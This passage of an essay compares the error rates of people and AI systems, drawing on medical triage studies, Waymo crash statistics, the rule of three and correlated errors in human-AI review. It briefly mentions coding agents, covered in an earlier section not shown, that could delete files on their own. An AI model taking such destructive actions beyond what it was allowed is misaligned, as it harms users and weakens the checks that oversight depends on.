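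Models may also score better because they write more. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and a busy doctor may not write down that the patient should return if she feels worse. A fairer test of serious errors would compare how often each doctor and model missed an action that could prevent severe harm, and would ask the doctors about anything they left out.

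In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated missed care from needless care. Ten doctors and five older models decided whether patients could look after themselves, needed to see a doctor, and needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three doctors 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors themselves. The doctors' own votes appear to have counted towards that majority, which would give them a small advantage. Three people tossing coins, for example, would each agree with their majority 75% of the time.

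Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. This could make sense if missing an illness is much worse than ordering a needless test, but some models, such as DeepSeek-R1-32B, did badly on both kinds of error. The models were also more sensitive to wording. When Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote patients' messages in a more colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Even in cases where most doctors gave the same answer before and after a rewrite, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 for Qwen2.5-32B.

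This sensitivity is close to what Schneier and Sanders describe, since a doctor would not expect a patient's choice of adjectives to change the advice. However, the study selected cases in which the doctors' majority opinion did not change, which made the doctors look consistent. It also did not grade missed care by potential harm, and its models were much weaker than those available in 2026. The two medical studies therefore do not show whether doctors or current language models make more of the most serious errors.

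### Conditions for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, people and machines should face the same cases, with the same information, enough time to use it, and the same opportunities to err. If a driverless car never uses freeways, the human record must exclude freeway crashes and miles.

Crash rates for people and machines must also use the same unit. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

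The same judge should grade errors by people and machines, preferably without knowing who made them. Jang's data on towing show how a seemingly neutral measure can mislead. In 791 crashes, only the driverless car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Companies have a driverless car towed if it can't continue by itself, even if it is barely damaged. When Jang counted a crash as severe if any vehicle was towed, backing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe backing crashes remained.

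An AI judge can pick up bias from the record it reads. Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify crashes from descriptions written by the companies. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. The companies' descriptions may have made it sound as if the other vehicle had hit their car.

Researchers should also count errors both before and after checks. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to calling a model unsafe just because it recognises fewer than 70% of laboratory hazards. If a person misses 20% of hazards and a model misses a different 30%, together they could miss only 6%. But as with two nurses checking a dose, this holds only if their misses are independent. If their probabilities of missing a hazard are *m* and *n*, and the correlation between their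 misses is *r*, then

**chance that both miss = m·n + r·√[m(1 − m)·n(1 − n)]**

If the person's and the model's misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 11.5% of hazards, almost twice as many as if their misses were independent. If the model misses every hazard the person misses, together they still miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

Radpour's calculation also assumes that the person acts on every warning. In the NOHARM study, doctors often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, although combining all of its suggestions with their own plans would have scored higher than either did alone. Researchers therefore need to test the person, the machine and the two together. The calculation applies only to a machine that gives advice. The coding agents described in the previous section could delete files themselves, so adding one created new opportunities for grave errors.

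Copies of one system can also make the same error at the same time. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 0.1% chance of making a certain grave error on a given day. If they err independently, about one makes it each day, and ten on the same day would be extremely unlikely. If 1,000 clinics use identical software, nothing may happen for years, and then all 1,000 may make the error at once because they get the same misleading input. The average rate is the same, but hospitals can usually treat one poisoned patient and may not be able to treat 1,000. In the NOHARM study, models reviewed another company's answers better than their own, probably because different systems share fewer blind spots.

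### How many clean trials a rare error requires

A machine, like a person, can have a perfect record simply because a grave error is rare. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error of probability *p*, equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the "rule of three":

**95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3/n**

| Trials without an error | Highest rate still consistent with the record |
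|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

Showing that an error happens less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without an error. The standard test of digit reading has only 10,000 images, so even a perfect score could not show that a program is nearly as reliable as Vance estimated drivers to be. By her count of 100 decisions per mile, showing that a machine matched her estimate would take 300 million miles without a death.

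The rule also explains why a safe-looking record can be weak evidence about the risk of death. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The upper bound is therefore six fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2. At that rate, human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of going the same distance without a fatal crash.

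A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was less likely than these drivers to be involved in one. After one fatal crash, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the total required rises to about 215 million miles; after two, it becomes 6.3 and the total rises to about 286 million. Waymo includes deaths among its serious crashes but does not report them separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable test.

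The trials must also be independent, and tests of AI systems often repeat much the same case. NOHARM's 1,100 items are 100 cases and ten variations on each. A model that gets one version wrong tends to get the others wrong too, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By a standard formula, the 1,100 items give only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. A model that made no severe errors on the test could still make them in about 2% of new cases.

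A self-driving car's past record becomes less informative after a software update. Waymo combines miles from every version of its software because dividing them would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for measuring how its cars have performed so far, but a new version could introduce an error that was absent from all the earlier miles. Waymo therefore also tests each version before release, including in simulations of dangerous situations that a car might drive millions of miles before encountering.
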